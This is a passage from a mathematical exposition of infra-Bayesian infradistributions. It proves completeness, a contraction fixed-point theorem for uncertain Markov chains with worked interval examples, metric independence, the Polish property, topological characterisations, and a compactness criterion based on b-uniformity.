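The value of every payoff can converge along a sequence of infradistributions without the limit being an infradistribution, as happened with the hypotheses "the outcome is at most n" in the first section. But if the outcome space X has a complete metric, every sequence of infradistributions that is Cauchy in the previous section's distance converges to an infradistribution. The metric has to be complete, because on (0, 1] with its usual metric the point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3, … form a Cauchy sequence without a limit.

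### The limit of a Cauchy sequence

Let H₁, H₂, … be the sets of a-measures that correspond to a Cauchy sequence of infradistributions. Their candidate limit is the set H of all limits of convergent sequences of a-measures whose nth point is in Hₙ.

To show that the Hₙ converge to H, we choose n large enough that Hₙ and all later sets lie within r of one another. From any point of Hₙ, we step to a nearby point of a later set, then to a nearby point of a still later one, and so on, choosing the sets so that the steps have lengths at most r, r/2, r/4, …. These points form a Cauchy sequence. By Kravchenko's theorem, the space of non-negative measures over X is complete because X is, so the sequence converges to an a-measure. This limit belongs to H and lies within 2r of the starting point. Conversely, every point of H is a limit of points from later sets, which all lie within r of Hₙ, so it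 also lies within r of Hₙ.

Most of the defining conditions hold for H because they hold along the sequence.

- H is closed, since a limit of points of H is again a limit of points from the Hₙ.
- H is convex, since mixing two sequences term by term gives a sequence that converges to the mixture of their limits.
- H is upper-complete, since adding the same constant to every b term in a sequence adds it to the limit.
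- H is normalised. Moving an a-measure by a distance r changes its b term by at most r, and changes λ + b by at most r because the constant 1 is a test function. The smallest values of b and λ + b are 0 and 1 in every Hₙ, so they are 0 and 1 in H.

Relative compactness of the measure parts takes more work because it concerns the whole set. Given r > 0, we can choose n so that H lies within r of Hₙ. The measures in Hₙ are relatively compact, so each is within r of some measure in a finite list. Every measure in H is within r of a measure in Hₙ, and therefore within 2r of a measure in the list.

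Such a finite list exists for every r. Given any sequence of measures in H, infinitely many of its terms lie within 2r of the same listed measure. If we keep those terms, repeat the selection on them with r shrinking to 0, and take one term from each round, we get a Cauchy subsequence. It converges because the space of measures is complete, so the measures in H are relatively compact.

The argument needs one Hₙ that is close to all of H. The hypotheses "the outcome is at most n" provide no such set, because each is at distance 1 from the next.

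Suppose instead that the nth hypothesis also requires outcomes of k or more to have probability at most 1/2ᵏ, for every k. If a distribution is allowed by the (n + 1)th hypothesis, moving its weight on n + 1 to n gives a distribution allowed by the nth, at a distance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the sequence is Cauchy. Its limit keeps the bounds on the probabilities but no longer requires the outcome to be at most n. Every hypothesis in the sequence has a finite support, but the smallest support of the limit is the whole space. The limit still has compact almost-support, since it gives outcomes of k or more a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ.

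### Stationary hypotheses for uncertain Markov chains

Completeness makes it possible to prove that an object exists by constructing a sequence that approaches it. Appel and Kosoy use it in this way to generalise a standard result about Markov chains. An ordinary Markov chain assigns to each state x a probability distribution for the next state. A crisp infra-Markov chain assigns to x a credal set K(x), which expresses partial knowledge of that distribution. If h is a crisp hypothesis about the current state, the hypothesis about the next state is

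K∗(h)(f) = h(g), where g(x) = K(x)(f).

The function g gives the worst-case value of f from each current state, and h then takes the worst case over current states. A hypothesis is stationary if K∗ leaves it unchanged.

**Fixed-point theorem.** Let X be a Polish space with a complete metric d in which no distance exceeds 1. Suppose that for some c < 1, the Hausdorff distance between K(x) and K(x′) is at most c · d(x, x′) for all states x and x′. Then exactly one crisp infradistribution is stationary, and repeated application of K∗ to any crisp infradistribution converges to it.

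Appel proves that K∗ is a contraction by constructing nearby points in the two sets, which requires a good deal of measure theory. The functional description gives a shorter proof. Let f be a 1-Lipschitz payoff with values in [−1, 1]. By the condition on K, g(x) and g(x′) differ by at most c · d(x, x′). So g has Lipschitz constant at most c and, since no distance exceeds 1, its values span a range of at most c. We can therefore add a constant to g to bring its sup norm below c, and dividing by c then gives a test function. For a crisp infradistribution, adding a constant to a payoff adds the same constant to its value, and rescaling the payoff rescales the value. Hence h(g) and h′(g) differ by at most c times the distance between h and h′, so K∗ multiplies every distance by at most c.

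The rest is Banach's fixed-point argument. The distance between successive iterates shrinks by a factor of c at each step, so the iterates form a Cauchy sequence. By completeness, they converge to an infradistribution, which is crisp because the two properties of crisp values just used carry over to limits. This limit is stationary because K∗ is continuous. It is the only stationary hypothesis, because K∗ would have to reduce the distance between two different ones while leaving both fixed.

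For example, suppose there are two states at distance 1. The chance of moving from state 0 to state 1 lies in [0.1, 0.3], and the chance of staying in state 1 lies in [0.4, 0.7]. The Hausdorff distance between these intervals is the larger of the endpoint differences 0.3 and 0.4, so c = 0.4.

Suppose the probability p of being in state 1 now lies in [a, b]. The lowest probability of being there next is 0.1(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.1 + 0.3p for a given p, and it is smallest at p = a. The highest is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is largest at p = b. So K∗ turns [a, b] into

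[0.1 + 0.3a, 0.3 + 0.4b].

The first two iterates from complete ignorance, [0, 1], are [0.1, 0.7] and [0.13, 0.58]. The stationary interval satisfies a = 0.1 + 0.3a and b = 0.3 + 0.4b, so it is [1/7, 1/2]. The error in the upper endpoint starts at 0.5 and is multiplied by 0.4 at each step, so it is about 0.00005 after ten steps.

For such chains, Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, instead collect the stationary distributions of ordinary Markov chains whose transition probabilities lie within the given bounds. If the chance of moving from 0 to 1 is always s and the chance of staying in 1 is always t, the stationary probability of state 1 is s/(1 − t + s). This increases in both s and t, so its extremes are 0.1/(1 − 0.4 + 0.1) = 1/7 and 0.3/(1 − 0.7 + 0.3) = 1/2, which give the same interval as before.

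The two methods do not always agree, because K∗ allows the transition probabilities to change from step to step. Suppose the chance of staying in state 1 is exactly 0.1 and the chance of moving from state 0 to state 1 lies in [0.1, 0.9]. With fixed probabilities, the stationary probability of state 1 lies in [0.1, 0.5]. The theorem applies with c = 0.8 and gives [0.1, 0.82]. The probability of state 1 reaches 0.82 when the chance of moving stays at 0.1 for a long time, which keeps the probability of state 0 at 0.9, and then jumps to 0.9 for one step. The wider interval is the right one for an agent that does not know whether the probabilities are constant.

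If every two distinct states are at distance 1, as in these examples, the contraction condition requires the possible next steps from different states to overlap. The condition fails for a chain that always switches between two states. That chain turns a probability p of state 1 into 1 − p, so every interval centred on 1/2 is stationary, and iteration from p = 0 alternates between 0 and 1.

The state space need not be finite or compact. Suppose that from any whole number n, a process returns to 0 with a probability in [0.3, 0.6] and otherwise moves to n + 1. Let the distance between any two distinct numbers be 1. If we choose the same return probability for any two starting points, their next-step distributions share at least 0.3 of their weight, so the theorem applies with c = 0.7. Under the stationary hypothesis, the probability that the state is at least k lies between 0.4ᵏ and 0.7ᵏ.

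States that are close together can satisfy the condition without any overlap. Edalat and colleagues study processes on [0, 1] that move from x to x/3 with probability p and to (x + 2)/3 with probability 1 − p, where p is known only to lie in some interval. Choosing the same p for two starting points brings them three times closer, so c = 1/3. For p = 0 the process converges to the point 1, while for p > 0 its stationary distribution gives the point 1 probability 0. An equal mixture of the stationary distributions for p = 0 and some p > 0 gives the point 1 probability 1/2, so it is not stationary for any fixed p, but it belongs to the theorem's stationary set because that set is convex.

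The method requires an operation that turns every credal set into another credal set. Caprio and colleagues point out that not every rule for updating credal sets does this. For instance, conditioning is undefined for a distribution that gives the observation probability 0.

### Changing the metric on the outcome space

The distance between infradistributions depends on the metric on X. For outcomes in [0, 1], the hypotheses "at most 0.5" and "at most 0.6" are 0.1 apart under the usual metric and 1 apart if all distances between outcomes are multiplied by ten. But Appel and Kosoy proved that all complete metrics on X with the same open sets give the same convergent sequences of infradistributions. The topology therefore doesn't depend on which of these metrics is chosen, which matters because the choice is often arbitrary.

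For closed sets in general, convergence in Hausdorff distance can depend on the chosen metric. On the half-line [0, ∞), consider the sets {1 + 1/n, 2 + 1/n, 3 + 1/n, …} for n = 2, 3, …. Under the usual metric they converge to {1, 2, 3, …}, because every point is within 1/n of its limit. The metric |x² − y²| is also complete and has the same open sets. But under this metric the distance between k + 1/n and k is more than 2k/n, which grows without bound as k increases, so the Hausdorff distance from the limit is infinite for every n.

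Infradistribution sets are also unbounded, but only because their b terms are, and the metric on X does not affect b terms. The proof therefore cuts the sets off at a level B of the b term. Suppose that Hₙ converges to H under a metric d₁ on X, and let d₂ be another complete metric with the same open sets.

We first show that the points of Hₙ with b ≤ B converge under d₁ to the points of H with b ≤ B. Let r be the distance between Hₙ and H, and let Λ be a common bound on the masses in these sets. A point of Hₙ with b just below B has a point of H within r, but that point may have b > B. To avoid this, we first mix the starting point with a point (m₀, 0) of Hₙ, which exists by normalisation, giving (m₀, 0) weight r/B. The mixture has b ≤ B − r, so the nearby point of H has b ≤ B. Mixing moves the starting point by at most r(2Λ + B)/B, which tends to 0 with r. The same argument works with Hₙ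 and H swapped.

Both lower parts are compact, and Hausdorff convergence of compact sets depends only on the topology. Such sets converge exactly when every point of the limit set is a limit of points from the sets in the sequence, and every choice of points from infinitely many of those sets has a subsequence that converges to a point of the limit set. The weak topology on a-measures does not depend on the metric of X, so the lower parts also converge under d₂.

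For the part of H above the cut, we use the fact that the measures in H are relatively compact. For any ε > 0, there is a finite list of these measures such that every measure in H is within ε of one on the list, in the KR distance defined by d₂. We can then choose B large enough that every measure on the list occurs in H with a b term of at most B.

Now take a point (m, b) of H with b > B. Some listed measure m′ is within ε of m, and H contains (m′, b′) for some b′ ≤ B. For large n, the lower part of Hₙ contains a point (m″, b″) within ε of (m′, b′). Since b″ ≤ B < b, the point (m″, b) is in Hₙ by upper completeness, and it is within 2ε of (m, b).

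For a point (m, b) of Hₙ with b > B, we use only the measure parts. The closures of the sets of measure parts are compact and converge under d₁, hence also under d₂. So for large n, m is within 2ε of some measure in H, and hence within 3ε of a listed measure m′. By upper completeness, H contains (m′, b). Therefore Hₙ also converges to H under d₂.

Complete metrics with the same open sets also have the same Cauchy sequences of infradistributions, because in a complete space the Cauchy sequences are exactly the convergent ones. But the distance between two sequences can tend to 0 under one such metric and not under another. For example, the distance between the point masses at n and n + 1/n tends to 0 under the usual metric but stays above 1 under |x² − y²|. Numerical error bounds therefore require a specified metric, but statements about limits and continuity do not.

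### Infradistributions over infradistributions

The space of infradistributions over a Polish space X is Polish. Since it is complete, we only need to find a countable dense subset to prove this.

Given an infradistribution set H and some ε > 0, the argument above shows that cutting H at a large enough level B and restoring upper completeness moves H by at most ε. (The required B may depend on H. A collection of infradistributions that allows a common B for each ε is b-uniform, a condition that matters for compactness.) The part of H below the cut is compact, so we can choose finitely many of its points such that every point in it is within ε of one of them. We then replace each chosen point with a nearby a-measure that has rational weights on finitely many points of a fixed countable dense subset of X, and a rational b term. The upper completion of the set of all mixtures of these replacements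 is within about 3ε of H.

This set must also be normalised, so we include in the finite list a point of H with b = 0 and a point with λ + b = 1, and we choose replacements for them that keep these values exactly. Rounding up the masses of all the other points keeps λ + b at 1 or more. There are countably many finite lists of such rational a-measures, so the infradistributions they generate form a countable dense subset.

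*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* stores infradistributions as finite lists of a-measures. By the density result, such lists can approximate any infradistribution, but the result gives no bound on their length.

The theory of infradistributions requires only that the outcome space be Polish, so infradistributions over X can themselves serve as outcomes. An infradistribution over them expresses partial knowledge of which hypothesis about X is correct. For example, suppose that the share of red balls in an urn lies in [0.2, 0.5] with probability at least 0.6, and is otherwise known only to lie in [0.1, 0.9]. In the worst case for a bet on red, the first hypothesis has probability exactly 0.6, so the bet is worth 0.6 · 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.16. Similarly, a bet on black is worth 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.34. The two-level hypothesis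 therefore reduces to the single interval [0.16, 0.66] for the probability of red.

### The topology without a metric

If every complete metric on X gives the same topology on infradistributions, it should be possible to describe that topology without a metric. For the non-empty compact subsets of a space, the Vietoris topology provides such a description. One of its basic open sets is determined by finitely many open sets O₁, …, Oₖ of the original space, and consists of all compact sets C that

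- lie inside the union of the Oᵢ, and
- meet every Oᵢ.

For closed intervals [a, b] inside [0, 1], take the open sets (0.1, 0.3), (0.1, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6). An interval lies inside their union and meets each of them exactly when 0.1 < a < 0.3 and 0.4 < b < 0.6. These are the intervals less than 0.1 away from [0.2, 0.5].

On compact sets, the Vietoris topology is the topology of the Hausdorff distance. This is because a compact set inside an open set is a positive distance from the outside, so a small enough change leaves it inside. For an unbounded closed set, that distance may be zero. The set {1, 2, 3, …} lies inside the union of the intervals (k − 1/k, k + 1/k), but shifting it by any amount between 0 and 1, however small, moves some points out of the union.

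For infradistributions, Appel and Kosoy start from finitely many open sets Oᵢ of a-measures, where the b terms in each Oᵢ have an upper bound. The corresponding basic open set consists of all infradistribution sets H such that

- H lies inside the union of the upper completions of the Oᵢ,
- H meets every Oᵢ, and
- the closure of the set of measures in H lies inside the set of measures that occur in the Oᵢ.

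The bound on b excludes open sets that become narrower as b grows. Let H be the set for a single distribution μ, which is the vertical ray above μ. H lies inside the open set of all (m, b) with m within 1/(1 + b) of μ. The ray above any other distribution, however close to μ, leaves this open set at some height, so without the bound H would have no margin.

H has points with arbitrarily large b terms, so with the bound in place, the Oᵢ alone can no longer contain H, but their upper completions can. If a point's b term is above the highest b term in the Oᵢ, whether the point belongs to these completions depends only on its measure.

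The condition on closures is needed because the measures in H may converge to a measure that is not in H. Suppose there is a single outcome, so that a measure is a mass λ, and let H consist of all pairs with 1 ≤ λ < 2 and b ≥ 1/(2 − λ) − 1. This is an infradistribution whose masses come arbitrarily close to 2 as b grows. It meets the open set O of all pairs with λ < 2 and b < 1, and it lies inside the upper completion of O, so the first two conditions hold. If we add to H the point with λ = 2 and b = B, and restore convexity and the other defining conditions, the new set is not contained in the upper completion of O. Yet the new point is only 1/(B + 1) from H, so the change is as small as we like when B is large. The third condition excludes H from the basic open set because the closure of the set of masses in H contains 2.

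With these changes, the topology is the same as that of the infra-KR distance. The main step is to show that any H satisfying the conditions is a positive distance from the points outside the upper completions. If it were not, some sequence of points in H would get arbitrarily close to those outside points. If the b terms of infinitely many points in the sequence stayed below some bound, a subsequence would converge to a point both in H and outside the upper completions, which is impossible. If the b terms instead tended to infinity, the measures would still have a convergent subsequence. Its limit would be in the closure of the measures in H but not among the measures in the Oᵢ, contrary to the third condition.

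Conversely, every ball around H contains a basic open set around H. We construct such a set by cutting H at a high level, covering the compact lower part with finitely many small balls, and adding a slightly thickened copy of the lower part as one more Oᵢ.

### Topologies from the order of information

Smaller credal sets carry more information, and this order alone gives a topology. Edalat and colleagues use it to treat imprecise probability in domain theory, a branch of mathematics that models computation as the gradual accumulation of information. For a compact metric space X, they order the non-empty compact sets of probability distributions on X by reverse inclusion and give them the Scott topology. A collection of these sets is open if, whenever it contains a set K, it contains every one of these sets that lies inside K, and whenever it contains the intersection of a decreasing sequence,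 it contains some member of the sequence.

Each basic open set consists of all K that lie inside a given open set U of distributions. In *Just Previsions*, Goubault-Larrecq (2026) calls the topology with these basic open sets the upper Vietoris topology. It drops the condition that K meet other open sets. The lower Vietoris topology, which he defines for closed sets, keeps that condition and drops the condition of lying inside an open set.

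The Scott topology distinguishes any two different credal sets, though sometimes only in one direction. The interval [0.2, 0.5] has a neighbourhood that does not contain [0.1, 0.9], such as the collection of all credal sets inside (0.15, 0.55). But every neighbourhood of [0.1, 0.9] contains [0.2, 0.5], because it contains every credal set inside [0.1, 0.9]. In Goubault-Larrecq's terms, the topology is T₀ but not T₁.

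Disjoint credal sets, such as [0.1, 0.2] and [0.4, 0.5], have disjoint neighbourhoods. Overlapping ones, such as [0.2, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.7], do not, because every neighbourhood of either contains their intersection [0.4, 0.5].

As a result, limits are not unique, so no metric can produce this topology. The constant sequence [0.2, 0.5], [0.2, 0.5], … converges to [0.2, 0.5] and also to every larger interval, including [0, 1]. Edalat and colleagues note that the single distributions are dense in this topology, whereas in the Hausdorff distance no single distribution is closer than 0.15 to [0.2, 0.5]. Worst-case values are also not continuous in the usual sense. The bet on red has value 0.2 along the constant sequence but 0 under one of its limits, [0, 1]. In general, the value under a limit is at most the lower limit of the values along the sequence.

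Such a one-sided guarantee is useful for computing with enclosures. In the first two-state Markov chain above, the iterates [0, 1], [0.1, 0.7], [0.13, 0.58], … form a decreasing sequence whose intersection is the stationary interval. Wherever the computation stops, the current interval contains the stationary one, so its worst-case values are lower bounds for those of the stationary interval. The order does not help with iteration from the single distribution p = 0, which gives [0.1, 0.3] and then [0.13, 0.42]. These intervals widen and do not contain the limit. The contraction theorem covers both cases and gives the rate of convergence.

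Edalat and colleagues also define a finer topology, the Lawson topology, which adds as open sets the complements of all collections of the form "all sets inside K". Each complement contains the sets that meet the open set outside K, so the Lawson topology restores the dropped half of the Vietoris topology. On the compact sets of distributions over a compact metric space, it is therefore the topology given by the Hausdorff distance.

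They nevertheless regard the Scott topology as the natural one for computation, and they show that even an ordinary probability measure, viewed as a function on open sets, need not be Lawson-continuous. Suppose we repeatedly remove ever smaller closed middle intervals from [0, 1], with a total length of 1/2. The lengths of the open sets left after each round fall towards 1/2, but the largest open set contained in all of them is empty and has length 0.

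This framework covers credal sets but not general a-measures with their b terms. Appel had earlier applied domain theory to functionals that need not be crisp or normalised. In Appel's ordering, h′ carries more information than h if h′(f) ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. For suitable compact outcome spaces, these functionals also form a domain with a countable basis, so a computer can approximate each one from below.

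## Convergence of expectations and the criterion for compactness

If infradistributions hₙ converge to h in the infra-KR distance, then hₙ(f) converges to h(f) for every bounded continuous payoff f. The converse holds for ordinary probability distributions, because the KR distance metrises the weak topology, but not for infradistributions, where hₙ(f) can converge to h(f) for every such f while the distance between hₙ and h stays the same. The converse holds inside any relatively compact collection of infradistributions, and Appel and Kosoy found three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a collection to be relatively compact.

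### From distance to expected values

For a bounded Lipschitz payoff f, hₙ(f) converges to h(f) because, by the definition of the distance, they differ by at most max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖) times the distance between hₙ and h. For other payoffs, we need a Lipschitz approximation that works for all the hₙ at once. We can find one if a single compact set is an ε-almost-support of every hₙ, and the following lemma provides such a set.

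**Union lemma.** If a collection of non-empty compact sets is itself compact in the Hausdorff distance, then the union of the sets is compact.

*LBIT Proofs 3*, another appendix to the December 2020 theory, proves the lemma with open covers. In a metric space, sequences give a shorter proof. Let y₁, y₂, … be points of the union, with each yₙ in a set Cₙ of the collection. Some subsequence of the Cₙ converges to a set C in the collection, so C contains points zₙ whose distance from yₙ tends to 0 along this subsequence. Since C is compact, some subsequence of the zₙ converges to a point of C, and the corresponding yₙ converge to the same point.

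Now suppose hₙ converges to h, and let Hₙ and H be the corresponding sets of a-measures. The measure parts of each set have compact closure. The measure parts of two a-measures are at most as far apart as the a-measures themselves, so these closures converge along with the Hₙ. Together with their limit they form a compact collection, and by the lemma their union is compact. Prokhorov's criterion then gives a common bound L on the masses and, for every ε > 0, a compact set K outside which every measure has mass at most ε. So h and every hₙ have L as a Lipschitz constant and K as an ε-almost-support.

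Given a bounded continuous f and any δ > 0, there is a bounded Lipschitz function g that stays within δ of f on K and satisfies ‖g‖ ≤ ‖f‖. Replacing f by g changes each of the values hₙ(f) and h(f) by at most Lδ + 2ε‖f‖, by the inequality for almost-supports that *LBIT Proofs 1* also uses as a lemma. Therefore

|hₙ(f) − h(f)| ≤ 2Lδ + 4ε‖f‖ + |hₙ(g) − h(g)|.

The last term tends to 0 because g is Lipschitz, and we can make the other two as small as we like by choosing ε and δ.

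Expectations can converge much more slowly for payoffs that are not Lipschitz. On [0, 1], the hypothesis "the outcome is at most 1/n" is at distance 1/n from "the outcome is 0". The payoff −x^(1/4) has value −n^(−1/4) under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. For n = 10,000, the distance is 0.0001 but the values differ by 0.1.

### Expected values that converge without the distance shrinking

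Let the outcomes be 0 and 1, at distance 1 from each other, and for n = 1, 2, 3, … let

hₙ(f) = min( f(0), f(1) + n ).

This is an infradistribution with two extreme minimal points, the point mass at 0 with b = 0 and the point mass at 1 with b = n. For any payoff f, f(1) + n is larger than f(0) once n exceeds f(0) − f(1). From then on hₙ(f) = f(0), so it converges to h(f) = f(0), the value of f when the outcome is certain to be 0.

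But the distance between hₙ and h is 1 for every n. For s > n, the payoff that is s/2 on outcome 0 and −s/2 on outcome 1 has value s/2 under h and n − s/2 under hₙ, and its Lipschitz constant is s. The ratio in the infra-KR formula is therefore (s − n)/s = 1 − n/s, which approaches 1 as s grows. In terms of sets, Hₙ contains the point mass at 1 with b = n, while the only distribution in H is the point mass at 0, which is at distance 1 from the point mass at 1. Increasing n increases b but does not bring this point of Hₙ closer to H.

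The hₙ do not converge to any other limit either, because their expected values would converge to those of the limit, and the limit would then have to be h. By the same calculation, the distance between hₙ and hₘ is 1 − n/m when n < m. The distance between hₙ and hₙ₊₁ is therefore 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to 0, but hₙ and h₂ₙ are always 1/2 apart.

Let n ≥ 1. If an agent's payoffs lie in [0, 1], then f(1) + n is at least 1 and f(0) is at most 1, so hₙ(f) = f(0), and the agent cannot distinguish hₙ from h. The metric separates them only by using payoffs that vary by more than n.

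Infradistributions like these can arise when an agent updates on an improbable observation. Suppose the agent starts with two candidate distributions that each give the observation probability 1/(n + 1). Under the first, the outcome is 0 if the observation occurs, and the agent receives 0 if it does not. Under the second, the outcome is 1 if the observation occurs, and the agent receives 1 if it does not. If f gives the payoff for each outcome when the observation occurs, the expected payoffs under the two candidates are f(0)/(n + 1) and (f(1) + n)/(n + 1). Updating keeps the n/(n + 1) as a b term and multiplies everything by n + 1 to restore normalisation, which gives hₙ. The agent can ignore the second candidate because, under it, the agent already does so well when the observation does not occur.

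We could make the hₙ converge by weakening the definition of convergence, for instance by requiring only uniform convergence among payoffs with a given bound on their size and steepness, but the space would then no longer be complete. On the whole numbers, let kₙ(f) be the smallest of f(0), f(1) + 1, …, f(n) + n. The kₙ would converge to the minimum of f(j) + j over all j, which is not an infradistribution, for the reason given in the section on non-compact spaces.

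### Why the converse holds for crisp infradistributions

In the counterexample, the payoffs that separate hₙ from h grow without bound as n increases. To compare two crisp infradistributions, it is enough to compare their values on the set T of 1-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1, 1] (as shown in the section on distance).

Let X be compact, let the hₙ be crisp, and suppose that hₙ(f) converges to a number h(f) for every continuous f. Then h is also a crisp infradistribution, because the defining properties of a crisp functional carry over to the limit and compact almost-support is automatic on a compact space. As in the proof for ordinary measures, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem gives, for every ε > 0, a finite list of functions such that every function in T is within ε of one on the list. Crisp functionals have Lipschitz constant 1, so replacing a function by a nearby listed one changes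 its value under hₙ and under h by at most ε each. The infra-KR distance between hₙ and h is therefore at most 2ε plus the largest difference between their values on the listed functions. That difference tends to 0 because the list is finite, and ε was arbitrary, so hₙ converges to h in this distance.

The same argument fails at its first step for hₙ(f) = min(f(0), f(1) + n). Every hₙ with n ≥ 1 agrees with the limit on all of T, but this does not imply agreement for larger payoffs.

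An infradistribution h is sharp if h(f) is the minimum of f over a fixed non-empty compact set C of outcomes. For example, the hypothesis "the outcome is at most 0.5" on [0, 1] is sharp, with C = [0, 0.5]. Sharp infradistributions are crisp, and their minimal points are all the probability distributions on C. For sharp infradistributions, *LBIT Proofs 3* uses a few explicit test functions to derive convergence of the sets from convergence of the values, without assuming that X is compact.

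Suppose the minimum of every bounded continuous f on Cₙ converges to its minimum on C, and fix ε > 0. Take a function that is 1 on C and falls linearly to 0 at distance ε from C. Its minimum on C is 1, so its minimum on Cₙ is eventually positive, and from then on every point of Cₙ is within ε of C. To show that every point of C is eventually within ε of Cₙ, choose finitely many points yᵢ of C such that every point of C is within ε/2 of one of them. The function min(1, 2d(x, yᵢ)/ε) has minimum 0 on C, so its minimum on Cₙ is eventually below 1, and Cₙ then has a point within ε/2 of yᵢ. Once this holds for all the yᵢ, every point of C is within ε of Cₙ.

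The infra-KR distance between two sharp infradistributions is the Hausdorff distance r between their sets of outcomes C and C′, capped at 2. The minima of a function in T on C and C′ differ by at most min(r, 2). If some point of C′ is at distance r from C, the function 1 − min(2, d(x, C)) attains this bound. Otherwise, the same function with C and C′ exchanged does.

### b-uniformity

The sets Hₙ in the counterexample contain a measure that occurs only with a very large b term. To exclude this behaviour from a collection of infradistributions, we need to quantify how much of an infradistribution lies at large values of b.

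To form H[B] for a level B ≥ 1, we delete every point with b > B from an infradistribution set H and then restore upper completeness. The result consists of the points (m, b) of H for which (m, B) is also in H. Since B ≥ 1, we keep the points with b = 0 and with λ + b = 1 that normalisation requires, so H[B] is again an infradistribution.

The cut removes exactly those measures that H pairs only with b terms above B. The Hausdorff distance between H and H[B] is therefore the greatest distance from any measure in H to the set of measures that H pairs with some b ≤ B. For any single H, this distance tends to 0 as B grows, as shown in the proof that the space is Polish. A collection of infradistributions is b-uniform if for every ε > 0 there is a single B for which every H in the collection is within ε of H[B].

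A single infradistribution can have minimal points with arbitrarily large b terms. One example, from the previous section, is the set of pairs over a single outcome with mass 1 ≤ λ < 2 and b ≥ 1/(2 − λ) − 1. Cutting this set at b = B removes the masses above 2 − 1/(B + 1), which moves the set by 1/(B + 1), so B = 99 is enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

Even across a whole collection, large b terms do no harm if the measures they belong to are close to measures lower down. Compare the counterexample with

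gₙ(f) = min( f(0), (1 − 1/n) f(0) + (1/n) f(1) + n ).

The second minimal point again has b = n, but its measure is only 1/n away from the point mass at 0. The gₙ form a b-uniform collection and converge to f(0) in the infra-KR distance. For hₙ, by contrast, a cut at B < n leaves only distributions in which outcome 1 has probability at most B/n. The point mass at 1 is 1 − B/n away from this set, which is 1/2 when n = 2B, so no B works for every n.

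### The compactness criterion and three ways to fail it

**Compactness criterion.** A collection of infradistributions over a Polish space X is relatively compact in the infra-KR distance exactly when

- some number L is a Lipschitz constant for every infradistribution in the collection,
- for every ε > 0, some compact subset of X is an ε-almost-support of every infradistribution in the collection, and
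- the collection is b-uniform.

For ordinary probability distributions, the Lipschitz bound and b-uniformity hold automatically, and having common almost-supports is the same as tightness, so the criterion reduces to Prokhorov's. In general, the Lipschitz bound prevents the mass of the a-measures from growing without bound, common almost-supports prevent that mass from leaving every compact subset of X, and b-uniformity prevents the b terms from growing without bound. Each of the following sequences violates exactly one of these conditions.

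On the outcomes 0 and 1, the infradistributions hₙ(f) = min(f(0), n f(1)) have no common Lipschitz bound. Their minimal points have b = 0, so cutting changes nothing, and the whole space is a compact support. But the masses go up to n. The payoff with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = −1 has value −n under hₙ, so hₙ and hₘ are at least |n − m| apart, and no subsequence converges. For payoffs in [0, 1] the values do converge, but the limit is f(0) when f(1) > 0 and 0 when f(1) = 0. This limit jumps as f(1) reaches 0, so no infradistribution has these values.

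The point masses hₙ(f) = f(n) on the whole numbers have no common almost-supports, although every mass is 1 and every minimal b term is 0. Any finite set excludes n when n is large, and is then not an ε-almost-support of hₙ for any ε < 1. Any two of these infradistributions are at least 1 apart.

**No b-uniformity.** The infradistributions min(f(0), f(1) + n) all have Lipschitz constant 1 and are defined on a compact space, but, as we have just seen, they are not b-uniform. This failure is the hardest of the three to notice, because the expected value of every function still converges to its expected value under an infradistribution.

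### Relatively compact collections satisfy the conditions

Suppose a collection lies inside a compact collection of infradistributions. The map that sends each infradistribution to the closure of its set of measures never increases distances, as in the proof about expected values, so it is continuous and sends the compact collection to a compact collection of compact sets. By the union lemma, all the measures in these sets lie in one compact set. Prokhorov's criterion then gives them a common bound on mass and, for every ε, a common compact set that holds all but ε of each measure. The bound is the common Lipschitz constant, and the compact sets are the common almost-supports.

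Appel proves b-uniformity by contradiction, but a direct argument also works and gives an explicit cut-off. The main step is to show that if H is within ε of H[B], and H′ is within r of H, then H′ is within 2r + ε of H′[B + r]. The proof of this step starts from any measure m′ in H′.

1. Some measure m in H is within r of m′.
2. Some measure m₁ within ε of m occurs in H with a b term of at most B.
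3. Some point (m₂, b₂) of H′ is within r of that point of H. Its b term is at most B + r, and m₂ is within r + ε + r of m′.

If a collection is relatively compact, then for every ε it has a finite list of members such that each member of the collection is within ε of one on the list. Each H on the list is within ε of H[B] for some level B that may depend on H. Let B* be the largest of these levels. By the step just proved with r = ε, every H′ in the collection is within 3ε of H′[B* + ε].

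### Collections that satisfy the conditions are relatively compact

Let H₁, H₂, … be any sequence from a collection that satisfies the three conditions. We need to show that it has a convergent subsequence. Because the sets Hₙ share a Lipschitz bound and almost-supports, all the measures that occur in them lie in a single compact set M.

For each j = 1, 2, 3, …, b-uniformity gives a level Bⱼ such that every Hₙ is within 1/j of Hₙ[Bⱼ]. The part of Hₙ with b ≤ Bⱼ is a non-empty compact subset of M × [0, Bⱼ], which is itself compact. By Blaschke's selection theorem, the non-empty compact subsets of a compact metric space form a compact space in the Hausdorff distance. (If finitely many points come within ε of the whole space, then every compact subset is within ε of some selection from those points, and there are only finitely many selections.)

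So for j = 1 there is a subsequence whose lower parts, cut at B₁, converge. Restoring upper completeness does not increase the distance between two sets, since we can raise a point and its neighbour by the same amount. The sets Hₙ[B₁] are therefore within 1 of one another far enough along the subsequence. Each Hₙ is within 1 of Hₙ[B₁], so these Hₙ are within 3 of one another.

We repeat the selection inside this subsequence with j = 2, then inside the new subsequence with j = 3, and so on. The sets in the jth subsequence are eventually within 3/j of one another. The diagonal sequence consists of the jth term of the jth subsequence for each j. From its jth term onwards, it is a subsequence of the jth subsequence, so its terms are also eventually within 3/j of one another. This holds for every j, so the diagonal sequence is Cauchy, and it converges because the space of infradistributions is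 complete.

In this proof, the Lipschitz bound and the almost-supports make M compact, and b-uniformity lets us replace unbounded sets with bounded ones with a known error. For the sets in the counterexample, we could still find a convergent subsequence of lower parts at every level B. These lower parts converge to the segment above the point mass at 0, but we can't conclude anything from this about the uncut sets, which all contain the point mass at 1.

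### When convergence of values is enough

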